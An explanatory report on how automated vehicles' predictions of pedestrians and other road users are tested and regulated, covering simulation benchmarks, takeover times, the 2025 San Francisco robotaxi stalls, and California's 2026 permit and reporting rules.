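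Take a recorded cyclist's speed. If the cyclist rides at 4 to 5 m/s at one moment, and a quarter of the simulated speeds fall in that range, the moment scores 0.25. If another moment scores 0.5, the score for the two together is their geometric mean:

√(0.25 × 0.5) ≈ 0.35

The original challenge did this for nine measurements. Four describe motion (speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration), three describe interaction (distance to the nearest object, time to collision, and collisions), and two describe the road (distance to its edge, and leaving it). The final score is a weighted average in which collisions and leaving the road count double. The 2025 version also counts red-light violations, according to *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026).

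The following scores come from Montali and colleagues for 2023, from *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) for 2024, and from *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) for 2025:

| Simulated road users | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps the same speed and heading | 2023 | 0.287 |
| MVTE, the 2023 winner | 2023 | 0.645 |
| An exact copy of the recording | 2023 | 0.722 |
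| SUMO, a rule-based traffic simulator | 2024 | 0.653 |
| Everyone keeps the same speed and heading | 2025 | 0.399 |
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 2025 | 0.699 |
| CNeVA, which lets engineers adjust behavior | 2025 | 0.715 |

The constant-speed model rose from 0.287 to 0.399 without getting any better, so scores from different years aren't comparable.

Even an exact copy of the recording scores below 1, because the method doesn't require a movement to happen at the right time. Montali and colleagues chose this to allow for the many reasonable ways a scene can unfold. But as a result, a simulated van can slow down two seconds late and still match the recorded speeds fairly well. The distance and time-to-collision measurements would detect some of these errors.

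A high score doesn't guarantee that simulated people react promptly either. The second-best team in 2023 updated its simulated road users' plans only once every two seconds. A car at 8 m/s travels 16 m in that time. Models trained without feedback from their own errors scored much worse when they replanned more often. The score of Waymo's baseline fell from 0.575 to 0.338 when it replanned ten times a second instead of twice a second.

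A model can score higher for realism on this scale and still make more mistakes. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, a model trained on 52 days of human driving scored 0.755, against 0.725 for the self-play drivers with human data, but it collided more often and completed fewer of its tasks.

Some entrants in the 2023 challenge discarded simulated futures that contained collisions. This made their simulations less realistic, because real traffic includes distracted drivers and crashes. It also makes the tested car look safer than it is when that car caused the discarded collision. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, describes a measure that counts only collisions among the simulated road users, which helps to distinguish a faulty simulation from a dangerous car. The challenge also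 left out anyone who appeared after the simulation started, such as a child running out from behind a parked van.

A bigger problem for testing is that the score compares simulated people with what happened in the recording. In the recorded merge, the car went behind the van, so no recording shows what the van's driver would have done if the car had gone ahead. A model could predict thousands of ordinary merges accurately and still be wrong about the one the new software attempts. Montali and colleagues suggest running the simulated road users against driving software that the simulation's developers don't control. That would expose simulated road users that fail to react, but there would still be no recording of the right reaction.

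### Whether to believe a simulation

A simulation can count toward approval only if the authority finds it credible. Under the EU regulation's 2022 text, the manufacturer submits a "simulation handbook" that covers who built and ran the tools, where the data came from, whether the code is correct, how well the simulation matches reality, and what uncertainty remains. The manufacturer chooses the measurements and thresholds. The authority assesses the documents and may run physical tests to check the tools.

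According to guidance from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), there are no common thresholds because there are so many kinds of simulation that setting meaningful limits for all of them is practically impossible. The JRC also considers a match with reality insufficient by itself, since any comparison covers limited conditions and real-world data are hard to get.

The guidance therefore offers scales from 0 to 4, borrowed from NASA, for rating each part of the argument. The top level for validation requires every output of a model to agree with the real system across its full range of operation. A manufacturer could get close to that for a braking model, but a pedestrian model would have to match everything that people do in the street.

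The EU regulation requires validation of the human models only indirectly. It lists four kinds of validation, and a manufacturer may do one or more of them. The phrase "road user interaction" appears only once, as an example of what an environment model may include. A manufacturer could therefore validate its sensor and vehicle models without ever comparing a simulated pedestrian with a real one. A strict authority could still object, because the manufacturer must show that the simulation is valid for the scenario concerned.

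The regulation doesn't prescribe any data for this either. The manufacturer documents the data it used and shows that they cover the functions it wants to simulate. It must also compare simulated results with physical tests, but these tests are weak evidence about people because the pedestrian on a test track is a dummy. The regulation also calls for enough validation scenarios that the tools will perform "in the same manner" in other scenarios. This is a reasonable requirement for a tire model, but nobody can guarantee it for simulated pedestrians.

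The requirement for sensitivity analysis is more useful. The manufacturer must vary the inputs and find which ones affect the results most. In the merge, the result changes from a 3.5 m gap to a collision at 5 m/s depending on whether the van's driver slows down or speeds up. The manufacturer would then have to estimate how uncertain that behavior is and add a safety margin if necessary. Simulations that include chance must also be exactly repeatable, so an official can rerun a failure that occurred in only one drive in a thousand.

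The UN rules of June 2026, including Regulation No. 185, also require credible virtual tests, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* includes a credibility framework. A June proposal to the UN's vehicle forum, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would have manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. An April proposal from the European Commission, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, is more specific about people and would explain that representative testing captures "a sufficiently broad range" of other road users' real behavior within the operational design domain. An official could use this to question the simulated pedestrians, but it is guidance, and the manufacturer still decides first what is sufficient.

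Regulators are also considering virtual tests for vehicle rules in general. At a workshop in May 2026, they had not yet agreed on uncertainties, safety margins, credibility levels and the skills auditors need, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing*.

### When the car and the simulated people share a mistake

Consider again the pedestrian who clears the car's path, hesitates and turns back. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 hesitating pedestrians turned back in a company's recordings, but that 30 in 1,000 do so in front of driverless cars. The company trains both its prediction software and its simulated pedestrians on these recordings. If the car hits half of those who turn back, 10,000 encounters would go like this:

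| | In the simulator | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians who turn back | 10 | 300 |
| Collisions | 5 | 150 |

The forecasts look accurate in the simulator because the software predicts that about 10 people will turn back and about 10 do. Running another million encounters would only measure the wrong rate more precisely. Developers of AI agents face the same problem when they test with simulated users, AI models playing the part of people.

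The 2023 challenge is circumstantial evidence that the conditions for such errors are common. According to Montali and colleagues, every entrant built mainly on existing motion-prediction work. Most used the same model, MTR, which had won Waymo's prediction contest the year before and whose code was public. The software that simulated people therefore closely resembled the software that predicts them, and entrants worked with the same dataset. This doesn't show how often a dangerous car passes a test as a result. Finding out would require comparing the same car's failures in the simulator and on the road.

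*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) sets up part of such an experiment. It tests five planners in four kinds of traffic, some of it produced by the same methods as the planners. A planner that does well only in traffic produced by its own method has probably learned habits that real drivers may not share.

Developers could reduce the problem by training the simulated people on separate recordings, preferably from another city and another company. They could also test with several kinds of simulated road user. The EU regulation suggests comparing different modeling approaches "whenever possible" to estimate uncertainty. SUMO is useful even though learned models score better on realism. Its drivers follow written rules, so they are less likely to repeat a mistake that a neural network picked up from the recordings.

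Separate models can still make the same mistake if their data include too few people turning back. Montali and colleagues propose collecting more close calls and collisions, and creating difficult starting conditions artificially. Adjustable models such as CNeVA could also help, because engineers can make a behavior more common in the test than in the data, though they have to think of the behavior first. For example, they could have 30 in 1,000 pedestrians turn back, or 300, and see when the car starts to fail.

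An independent check by officials may not help if it uses the manufacturer's simulator. Another Commission proposal for the UN guidance would allow virtual tests when officials confirm a manufacturer's results, within the capability of the tools used. If those tools are the manufacturer's own, the officials' new scenarios will simulate pedestrians in the same way. Officials could avoid this by keeping their own recordings of real people, which the manufacturer has never seen, and checking the simulated people against them.

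### What a dummy can show

The EU regulation does not allow approval on simulation alone. The authority must carry out or witness physical tests, and it chooses combinations of speeds, targets and positions, so a manufacturer can't prepare for just one. The track tests include:

- a pedestrian dummy that crosses at 5 km/h, sometimes with a ball or shopping bag nearby
- a pedestrian dummy that walks along the lane or swerves within it
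- a cyclist dummy that crosses at 15 km/h, or rides straight on while the car turns right across its path
- a pedestrian dummy that emerges from behind an obstruction in a parking facility
- a vehicle ahead that brakes at 6 m/s² or harder until it stops

Track tests are good evidence about detection and braking, because the car's sensors must find a real object and its brakes must stop it in time. Simulations often don't test detection. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, lets manufacturers assume perfect perception in its protocol for virtual crash-avoidance tests. The protocol requires virtual targets to have the same dimensions as the physical ones, which makes the two tests comparable but doesn't make the virtual pedestrian behave any more like a person.

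Test dummies also reproduce only a narrow range of behavior. A dummy moving at 5 km/h (1.4 m/s) is slower than the average crossing speeds of 1.5 to 1.9 m/s in the IEEE working group's review. An authority can add faster dummies, and could program one to stop and turn back, but it would still turn on schedule whatever the car did.

For the same reason, a dummy can't negotiate. On a narrow street, a car may slow to let a pedestrian go first, and the pedestrian may wave it through. Pedestrians also look to check that the driver has seen them, and may hesitate if the driver's seat is empty. An engineer can turn a dummy's head toward the car, but the dummy won't react to an empty seat or to a car that edges forward to test who will yield.

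Tests under the EU regulation are meant to confirm "reasonable cooperative and anticipatory behaviour" when the car merges in dense traffic or drives near pedestrians and cyclists. The physical tests include drives on public roads, where real people may be waiting at crossings. Those people can negotiate who goes first, but the authority can't ask them to step out in front of a car or repeat the same behaviour for the next car it tests.

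## People expected to take over or help

The maker of an automated vehicle may have to predict the behavior of the person who is supposed to take over or help, as well as that of pedestrians and other drivers.

| Helper | Where they are | What the maker counts on |
|---|---|---|
| Test driver | In the driver's seat, watching the road | Takes over at once, often without a warning |
| Fallback-ready user of a Level 3 car | In the driver's seat, free to look away | Takes over within seconds of a request |
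| Remote assistant | In an office, possibly abroad | Answers when the vehicle requests advice |

### How long a takeover takes

Takeover time runs from the request to take over, or from the hazard if there is no request, to the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers often define that input as turning the wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The mean of the average times reported for 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 s, with a standard deviation of 1.45 s. The averages ranged from 0.69 s to 19.79 s, and the longest came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown.

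Some studies changed one condition and compared the results:

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device, against not holding one | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, against staying alert | +1.19 s |
| A visual task with the hands free, against no task | +0.29 s |
| A warning sound, against a visual warning alone | −1.41 s |
| The second takeover, against the first | −1.00 s |

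The results for closed eyes and warning sounds come from five or fewer studies each.

People also responded faster when the situation was urgent. The average was 2.25 s when a collision was at most 8 s away or participants had been told to hurry, and 3.95 s when there was little or no urgency. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats, so a driver who responded slowly in a relaxed experiment may have been able to respond faster. A fast response isn't always a good one, since some people who had very little time braked or swerved dangerously.

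Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) calculated an average takeover time of just 1.14 s from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. Most of those drivers were probably test drivers who were already watching the road.

### Why the average is the wrong limit

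A car that allowed its driver 2.72 s to take over, the average time, would not give slower drivers enough time. Zhang and colleagues warn that collision risk depends on the slowest responses. Their standard deviation of 1.45 s doesn't show how slow those responses are, because it measures how much the average times differ between conditions, and those averages don't show how slow individual drivers were.

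One condition listed by Liang and colleagues gives a better idea of the spread among people. Participants were talking on the phone when a vibration told them to take over urgently. They took 2.49 s on average, with a standard deviation of 1.35 s. Takeover times are typically right-skewed, which means that most people respond fairly quickly and a few take much longer. If these times follow a lognormal curve, a common right-skewed shape, the results would be:

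| Time allowed | Drivers who have not yet responded |
|---|---|
| 2.49 s (the average) | 40% |
| 5 s | 5% |
| 7 s | about 1 in 90 |
| 10 s | about 1 in 700 |

If a fleet made 7,000 such requests a day and allowed 10 s for each, about ten drivers a day would respond late. Even those who respond in time have only begun to steer or brake.

The true number of late drivers could be higher. Zhang and colleagues note that studies excluded people who never responded from their averages. A curve fitted to alert volunteers also can't describe a driver who has fallen asleep.

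Researchers have most often tested giving drivers 7 s to take over, and the studies that Liang and colleagues list in their review recommend limits from 5 to 15 s. With a longer limit, a driver who sees nothing wrong may dismiss the early request as a false alarm. The review therefore proposes setting the limit at the driver's predicted takeover time plus a buffer. In the studies it lists, the recommended limits left an average buffer of 6 s after an average takeover time of 2.65 s. A variable limit would suit slow drivers better, but the car would have to predict in real time how quickly its driver will take over, and that prediction can be wrong too.

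### What the rules require in the driver's seat

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 lane keeping, calls the takeover request a transition demand. When the car issues one, it must keep driving and turn off whatever the driver was watching on its built-in screens. If the driver hasn't taken over at least 10 s after the request, the car may begin slowing to a stop.

The regulation's speed limit was originally 60 km/h and is now 130 km/h. The current version also allows lane changes, according to *ALKS*, a page from RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. In 10 s, a car travels 167 m at the original limit and 361 m at the current one. Few sudden hazards are visible that far ahead, so the regulation makes the system responsible for emergency braking. It relies on the driver mainly for problems that develop slowly, such as the end of a suitable road. If the driver never responds, the car stops,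 possibly in a motorway lane.

The car must also monitor whether the driver could respond. It may treat the driver as available only if it has detected at least two signs, such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls, in the past 30 s. Otherwise it must warn the driver, and issue a transition demand if the warning lasts 15 s. This is a reasonable way to detect sleep, but a driver engrossed in a film would pass. The regulation allows that driver to look away, so the monitoring can't show whether they know what the traffic is doing.

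UN Regulation No. 171 has covered Level 2 assistance systems since September 2024. Its text on EUR-Lex leaves responsibility with the driver but treats inattention as something the maker should expect. The system must monitor whether drivers are engaged and give stronger warnings if they aren't. The maker must also guard against foreseeable misuse and must not mislead customers about what the system can do.

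### Better automation, less attentive drivers

A test driver has the hardest monitoring job, because the system may fail without issuing a takeover request. The Uber vehicle in the Tempe crash had a test driver in the seat. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the state's April 2026 rules, requires test drivers to monitor the vehicle and be able to take control immediately. They need a good driving record and practice in recovering from hazardous situations, and their training must match the maturity of the system. These are sensible requirements for choosing and preparing drivers, but the sections on test drivers don't require a camera or any other check on attention during the drive. They also limit working hours only for drivers of heavy trucks.

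Watching a system that rarely fails is tiring. Liang and colleagues list long periods of passive monitoring among the causes of fatigue, which can turn into drowsiness. In Zhang and colleagues' statistical model, drivers took 1.62 s to take over from a Level 2 system and 2.15 s from a Level 3 system under otherwise similar conditions. The model can't fully separate the effect of automation from other differences between the experiments, such as how much time drivers had.

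Drivers who rarely have to take over also get little practice. People in the experiments responded about 1 s faster the second time, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. A driver whose car needs help once a year, rather than every day, is closer to a first-time participant, except that participants know they are in an experiment. So an improvement that makes takeovers rarer may also make each one slower, and at 130 km/h a car travels another 36 m during each second of delay. The maker therefore can't assume that the risk falls in proportion to the number of requests. Laboratory sessions can't show how large this effect becomes after a year of uneventful driving.

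### The San Francisco blackout

A robotaxi has no driver to monitor, and the European Union's rules on driver-availability monitoring (EUR-Lex) exempt fully automated vehicles. When a robotaxi needs human judgment, it can usually stop and wait for a remote assistant, so a few seconds' delay matters much less, as long as someone is free to answer.

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant for confirmation and wait for the answer before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company introduced these checks during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

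Waymo (2026) reported to the state's utilities commission that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level, answers slowed, and some vehicles waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

The fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of them, the vehicle drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, staff or emergency crews had to retrieve it. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. After a March 2026 hearing, the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. This appears to be a count of stops, since Waymo had only 829 vehicles in the area.

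According to SFCTA, at least three stopped vehicles hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get vehicles moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California State Assembly briefing. Passengers were also calling. One told Transport Topics about giving up on customer support after three minutes and walking.

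### When every car needs help at once

Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote staff it has per vehicle, so nobody outside the company can check its staffing calculation. But what happened is consistent with Waymo having planned its staffing as if one car's need for help did not affect the chance that another would need it.

Suppose 800 cars each make one request an hour, at unrelated times, and each request occupies an assistant for 30 seconds. On average, about 7 assistants would be busy. With 15 on duty, a car would almost never wait, because more than 15 requests would be open at once only about 0.14% of the time.

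Now suppose a power cut makes each car request help after every 15 minutes of driving. The cars would make 3,200 requests an hour if they all kept moving, but 15 assistants can answer only 1,800. A queue builds up until about 350 of the 800 cars are standing still, and each waits about 11 minutes for an answer. Thirty assistants could keep up, but most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day.

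The stopped cars also create more work. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular vehicles first. An assistant who sees one car at a time may not know which to free first.

A power cut can affect a whole fleet of automated vehicles at once. "This is not an edge case," the head of George Mason University's autonomy and robotics center said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). An earthquake or a phone network failure could do the same.

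Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that vehicles there make fewer requests. This should shorten the queue, but partly by removing a human check. Waymo's vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, which suggests that many of the checks were unnecessary. However, the total doesn't show how many crossings a person confirmed, or how often an assistant told a car to wait.

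### California's rules for remote staff

Since July 1, 2026, companies applying to test light driverless vehicles in California, or to renew or change their permits, have had to certify that they run a dedicated phone line for emergency officials. Staff who know the vehicle's situation must answer within 30 seconds. Officials standing near a vehicle must be able to reach these staff just as quickly through its two-way voice device. The company must also be able to immobilize the vehicle, let an official move it, or move it as the official directs. If officials send an electronic message closing off an emergency area, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

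Those duties address the 53-minute call but don't directly address the queue of waiting cars. The section on remote assistants sets no deadline for answering a vehicle's own request and no minimum number of staff. Instead, the California DMV requires the company to describe how it assigns requests and decides how many assistants to keep available. An official could use that description to ask what happens if every car in a district requests help within the same ten minutes.

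The state also regulates remote assistants more lightly than remote drivers, who steer and brake from a distance. Both need training and certification for each type of task, and a valid driver's license, which can be a foreign one. Only remote drivers need a permit and three years of good driving history, and the company must assess the risk of fatigue only for them. The lighter rules for assistants make less sense if a tired assistant can do more than delay a car, for example by wrongly confirming that an intersection is clear.

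### Where human backup is worth having

The best argument for human backup is that designers can't foresee everything. A car that can request help doesn't have to guess what a police officer's gesture means, and Waymo's assistants usually answer promptly. Without them, a car would have to guess or stay where it is.

That argument is much stronger for a stationary car than for one moving at motorway speed. A remote assistant can take ten seconds to study a confusing scene, but a Level 3 driver may need that long to look up and find the brake. A safety case should therefore give little credit for a human who has to prevent an imminent collision, unless the maker has evidence about the slowest drivers.

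That evidence is becoming available for Level 3 cars. Regulation No. 157 requires them to record transition demands and takeovers, so authorities could measure how long drivers take to respond on ordinary journeys, when they aren't expecting a test. For remote assistance, Koopman told Axios that Waymo should hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. A useful drill would have hundreds of vehicles request help at once, without warning the assistants, and measure how long the last vehicle waits.

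## Supervised road miles and state permits

On public roads, an automated vehicle encounters people whose behavior is unscripted. During supervised testing, a driver behind the wheel can take over if the vehicle misjudges them. California requires a minimum number of supervised miles before a company may test without a driver, and then a minimum number of driverless miles before it may start commercial service.

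### From test driver to paying passenger

A 2012 California law required the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write safety rules for automated vehicles. Rules for testing with a driver followed in 2014, according to the DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017). Rules for driverless testing and commercial deployment came in 2018, and the DMV rewrote the whole set in April 2026.

A company must first test its vehicles under controlled conditions that resemble the intended operational design domain, and show that it could pay $5 million in damages. It then needs a separate permit for each stage:

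| Permit | Miles needed first, light vehicle | Miles needed first, heavy truck |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | None | None |
| Driverless testing | 50,000 with a test driver | 500,000 with a test driver |
| Driverless deployment | 50,000 more without a driver | 500,000 more without a driver |

A robotaxi needs 100,000 miles in total, and a truck needs 1 million. Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, notes that 200,000 of the truck's miles must be in California. Vehicles with a top speed of 20 to 25 mph need only 10,000 miles at each stage. A Level 3 car, which keeps a person in the driver's seat, skips the driverless stage.

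Members of the public may ride in a test vehicle, but only for free. To charge them, a robotaxi company needs a deployment permit from the DMV and permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger carriers. The DMV regulates how the vehicle drives. Under the deployment program it set up in 2020, the commission reviews the company's plan for protecting passengers and collects trip data. In August 2023 the commission voted 3–1 to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, although city officials objected that the cars were getting in the way of emergency crews.

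In California, a company must drive another 25,000 test miles and describe an updated safety case before it takes a deployed light vehicle into a new area, adds a type of road, changes its operating hours or raises its top speed by more than 15 mph. The DMV lists seven such changes, and new driving software is not among them. A company can therefore replace the network that predicts pedestrians without driving new test miles or amending its permit, although the DMV can ask about the change. The DMV had proposed that companies report material changes to a safety case within ten business days, but it withdrew the proposal after companies objected that "material" was unclear.

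### What the 2026 rules ask about other people

Under the 2018 rules, a company applying to deploy its vehicles had to summarize its test miles, methods and collisions, but the rules set no minimum distance. The company also had to certify that it was "satisfied" from its own tests that the vehicles were safe. The 2026 rules keep that certification and also require the company to describe a safety case. The DMV must decide whether the system poses an "unreasonable risk" of death or injury. Inside Global Tech points out that the rules don't define that term.

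The California DMV lists 14 elements that the description must address, but some of the details under them are optional. Under the element on how the company will use the vehicle, the description "may include" the types of interactions with other road users. Under the element on testing, it "may include" how the tests cover known and unknown unsafe scenarios. Under the element on remote assistance, it "shall include" the average and maximum delay between the vehicle and the assistant. A company must therefore report this delay, but it can choose whether to describe how the car deals with a pedestrian who hesitates.

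The testing and deployment rules include no test of predictive accuracy. The word "predict" appears once, in a passage about crash simulations. The company may still address prediction indirectly, because it must describe its evidence for the "safety of the intended function", the subject of ISO 21448. The description must follow relevant standards and best practices, but the company chooses which ones.

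California's DMV asks for a description rather than the evidence itself because the evidence "may be highly technical and voluminous", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026). The department also says that no single standard exists for automated driving, so it wants companies to explain which methods they used. That is a reasonable argument against imposing one standard, but a less convincing reason not to collect the evidence, since an official who reads only a summary can't redo the calculations behind it.

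The rules allow, but do not require, the DMV to consult outside experts on a safety case, under a duty of confidentiality. They also let the department demand any further information it considers necessary. An expert could use that power to ask for forecasts and compare them with what pedestrians did.

After a collision, the DMV may also request technical data from the last 30 seconds. Its examples include camera footage showing the objects the car was tracking, their distance and relative speed, and the steering and braking commands. The list is open-ended but doesn't mention the car's forecasts. An investigator with only the listed data could see that the car had tracked a cyclist for four seconds, but would have to infer what the car had predicted the cyclist would do.

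The 2026 rules also give the DMV more ways to respond to a problem. The old rules provided for suspending or revoking a permit, as the state did with Cruise in 2023. The department can now also reduce a fleet, shrink its operational design domain, cut its hours or require a person on board. These narrower restrictions suit errors in predicting people, which are often confined to certain places and times. If a company's cars misjudged children, for example, the DMV could keep them away from schools in the afternoon while the company fixed the software. The company can have a restriction lifted by submitting data that show how it has dealt with the problem.

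The DMV's rules include a restriction of this kind for driverless trucks, which may not use local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less unless those roads are on a direct route to somewhere like a depot or charging station. The DMV says it added the restriction because residential neighborhoods, school zones and urban cores are complex. Keeping trucks out of those places reduces the number of pedestrians they have to predict.

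### Why California dropped disengagement reports

A disengagement occurs when the automated system stops driving during a test, usually because the test driver takes over. Companies had to report disengagements, miles and collisions to the state every year, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *California Prepares Driverless Testing Regulations for the Next Wave of AVs*. People ranked companies by miles driven per disengagement.

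The score was misleading because it depended on the test drivers' instructions. Suppose two companies each drive 50,000 miles with identical software. One tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure, and they do so 100 times. The other tells its drivers to wait until a collision looks likely, and they take over ten times. The second company scores ten times better, even though it put the people around its cars at more risk.

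Companies opposed the reports on similar grounds, and California DMV agreed that many disengagements were routine or precautionary. The 2026 rules replace the disengagement reports with two kinds of monthly report. Companies that test without a driver must report each time a vehicle stops in a travel lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. Companies that test with a driver must report each takeover in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure".

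The rules define such a failure as a "malfunction" that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. But a wrong prediction is often not a malfunction, which is why ISO 21448 exists. If a test driver took over to brake for the pedestrian who turns back, the takeover would have been included in the old reports, as the DMV describes them, but a company could reasonably leave it out under the new definition.

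The wording does allow a broader reading. The definition covers situations where the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited", and companies must choose a cause from a list that includes "actions of other road users". The DMV may well want companies to report takeovers made to avoid hitting someone. If so, it should say that these count whether or not anything malfunctioned.

The new rules close one loophole by requiring a company to report a failure even if its simulations suggest that no crash would have followed. Without this requirement, a company could omit a failure because its simulated pedestrian always stepped back.

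### What hard braking shows

The DMV also collects braking events during testing. California DMV defines one as braking that meets all of these conditions:

- the deceleration exceeds 5 m/s² for at least half a second
- the vehicle loses at least 3 m/s of speed
- the posted limit is 35 mph or higher

A car that anticipates people well should seldom need to brake this hard, because it can slow gently as soon as a conflict seems possible. The report includes the type of object that triggered the braking, its distance and how fast the car was closing on it. Those numbers make it possible to work out how much braking the car needed:

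closing speed² ÷ (2 × distance)

Suppose a car brakes hard while closing on a pedestrian at 15 m/s. If the pedestrian is 20 m away, the car must decelerate at 5.6 m/s² to stop in time, so the hard braking was justified, though it may have started late. If the pedestrian is 60 m away, 1.9 m/s² would have been enough, so the car probably predicted a movement that didn't happen or misinterpreted its sensor data. When the reported trigger is "no recognized object", the problem is more likely to be perception.

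The report doesn't cover when the car first detected the pedestrian or what it forecast. A child who ran out from behind a truck and an adult whom the car had misread for several seconds could produce the same entry. The DMV had proposed that companies describe the causes of each event, but dropped the proposal because it would have required a lot of manual review. A low count is also ambiguous, because a car that never brakes for pedestrians would have no braking events to report before a collision.

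The speed limit condition excludes many of the most informative cases. California's usual limit in residential and business districts is 25 mph, and cars meet the most pedestrians on those streets. California DMV gives two reasons for leaving out slower roads. Braking there is often a sensible response that the public might misread, and unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads. Both reasons are fair if the concern is the driver behind, but a sudden stop for a pedestrian at 20 mph is at least as useful as one at 40 mph as evidence about prediction.

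Companies also file regular braking reports only during testing. A company applying for a deployment permit submits the previous year's braking events, but once its vehicles are in commercial service it reports only collisions, miles, immobilized vehicles and, for Level 3 cars, system failures. The state therefore stops receiving this evidence just as the fleet starts to meet far more people.

### What 50,000 miles can prove

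Suppose a vehicle has some kind of event, such as an injury crash, at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance that it drives m miles without one is

e^(−rm)

The highest rate that is still plausible is the one that makes this chance 5%. That rate is r = 3 ÷ m, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 50,000 miles without an event, the 95% upper bound is 3 ÷ 50,000, or 60 events per million miles.

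| Miles without an event | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 60 per million miles |
| 100,000 | 30 per million miles |
| 1 million | 3 per million miles |
| 250 million | 1.2 per 100 million miles |

American drivers have roughly two police-reported crashes per million miles. A driver with that crash rate would get through 50,000 miles without a crash about 90% of the time. A system that crashed ten times as often would still do so 37% of the time, so 50,000 miles without a crash is weak evidence that the system is as safe as a person.

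Deaths are much rarer, at about 1.2 per 100 million miles in the United States. Showing with 95% confidence that a system does no worse would take about 250 million miles with no deaths, or about 400 million with one. If Waymo's million trips a month in California average 4 miles each, its passengers travel 50,000 miles in about nine hours and would take about five years to travel 250 million.

The formula also assumes that the system stays the same, but developers change the software throughout testing. Supervised miles also understate how often the system would crash on its own, because a test driver prevents some of those crashes. To estimate how many, engineers have to simulate what would have happened if the driver had not taken over, and the result depends on how the simulated people behave.

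The 50,000-mile minimum looks even weaker as a test for one particular prediction error. At an average of 20 mph, 50,000 miles is 2,500 hours of driving. At the rate assumed in the earlier example, one dangerous encounter with a returning pedestrian per 1,000 hours, a company would expect two or three during the stage. A car that mishandled half of these encounters would have a 29% chance of finishing the stage without mishandling any.

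The rules also set no maximum number of collisions, system failures or braking events for the test miles. The company submits its data with an assessment, and the DMV decides how to interpret the data.

### Arguments over miles as a gate

The DMV's director, Steve Gordon, presented the 2026 rules as a gain for safety, transparency and accountability, according to Automotive Fleet. The mileage minimums can contribute to these goals, although they provide little evidence about rare crashes. An error that a car makes once every 100 hours would occur about 25 times in 50,000 miles, with a test driver there to catch it. The minimums also force companies to test in stages, so they can't remove the driver after only a few good weeks. Road testing also exposes the car to people who respond to it, which track dummies don't do.

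The main criticism is that miles measure experience poorly. A mile on an empty road at dawn counts as much as a mile past a school at the end of the school day. Light vehicles must cover their miles "throughout" the operational design domain, so a company can't log them all by circling one business park, but the rules don't set how much of the driving must be among pedestrians.

Truck companies may drive up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles at each stage in other states, if conditions there are "the same or comparable". California DMV explains that comparable means similar in road type, speed, lane use, climate, signs and markings. The list doesn't include how people drive or walk, so a company could complete most of the required miles among drivers who leave larger gaps than Californians do.

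In their comments on the new rules, companies argued for measures more directly connected to safety. They won that argument over disengagements, and it applies equally to miles. A better minimum would count encounters. For instance, the state could require a company to log 1,000 crossings in which a pedestrian hesitated near the car's path, and to record the car's forecast each time. A company would need many more than 50,000 miles to collect rare, dangerous encounters, but ordinary hesitation is common enough to test whether the forecasts are roughly right.

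### Texas, Arizona and the Zoox exemption

Other states require less before a driverless service starts. Arizona requires a company to submit a plan for how police should deal with its vehicles, and a written statement that the vehicles can obey traffic law and reach a safe stop if the system fails. A 2025 Texas law requires state authorization for commercial driverless vehicles. To get it, a company must make similar statements, confirm that its vehicles carry recording devices and provide a plan for emergency crews. The state can restrict, suspend or revoke the authorization if the vehicles endanger the public.

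Neither state sets a minimum number of test miles or requires a safety case. Both rely mainly on the company's assurances beforehand and on enforcement afterwards, much as the federal government does. The missing minimum may matter less than it seems, because 50,000 miles can prove so little. The lack of monthly reports from the testing stage is a bigger problem, since officials may learn of a pattern of bad predictions only when cars start hitting people or blocking streets.

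Zoox's federal exemption of July 2026 excuses its robotaxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals, from equipment standards written for cars with a human driver. It doesn't establish that the vehicle predicts pedestrians well.

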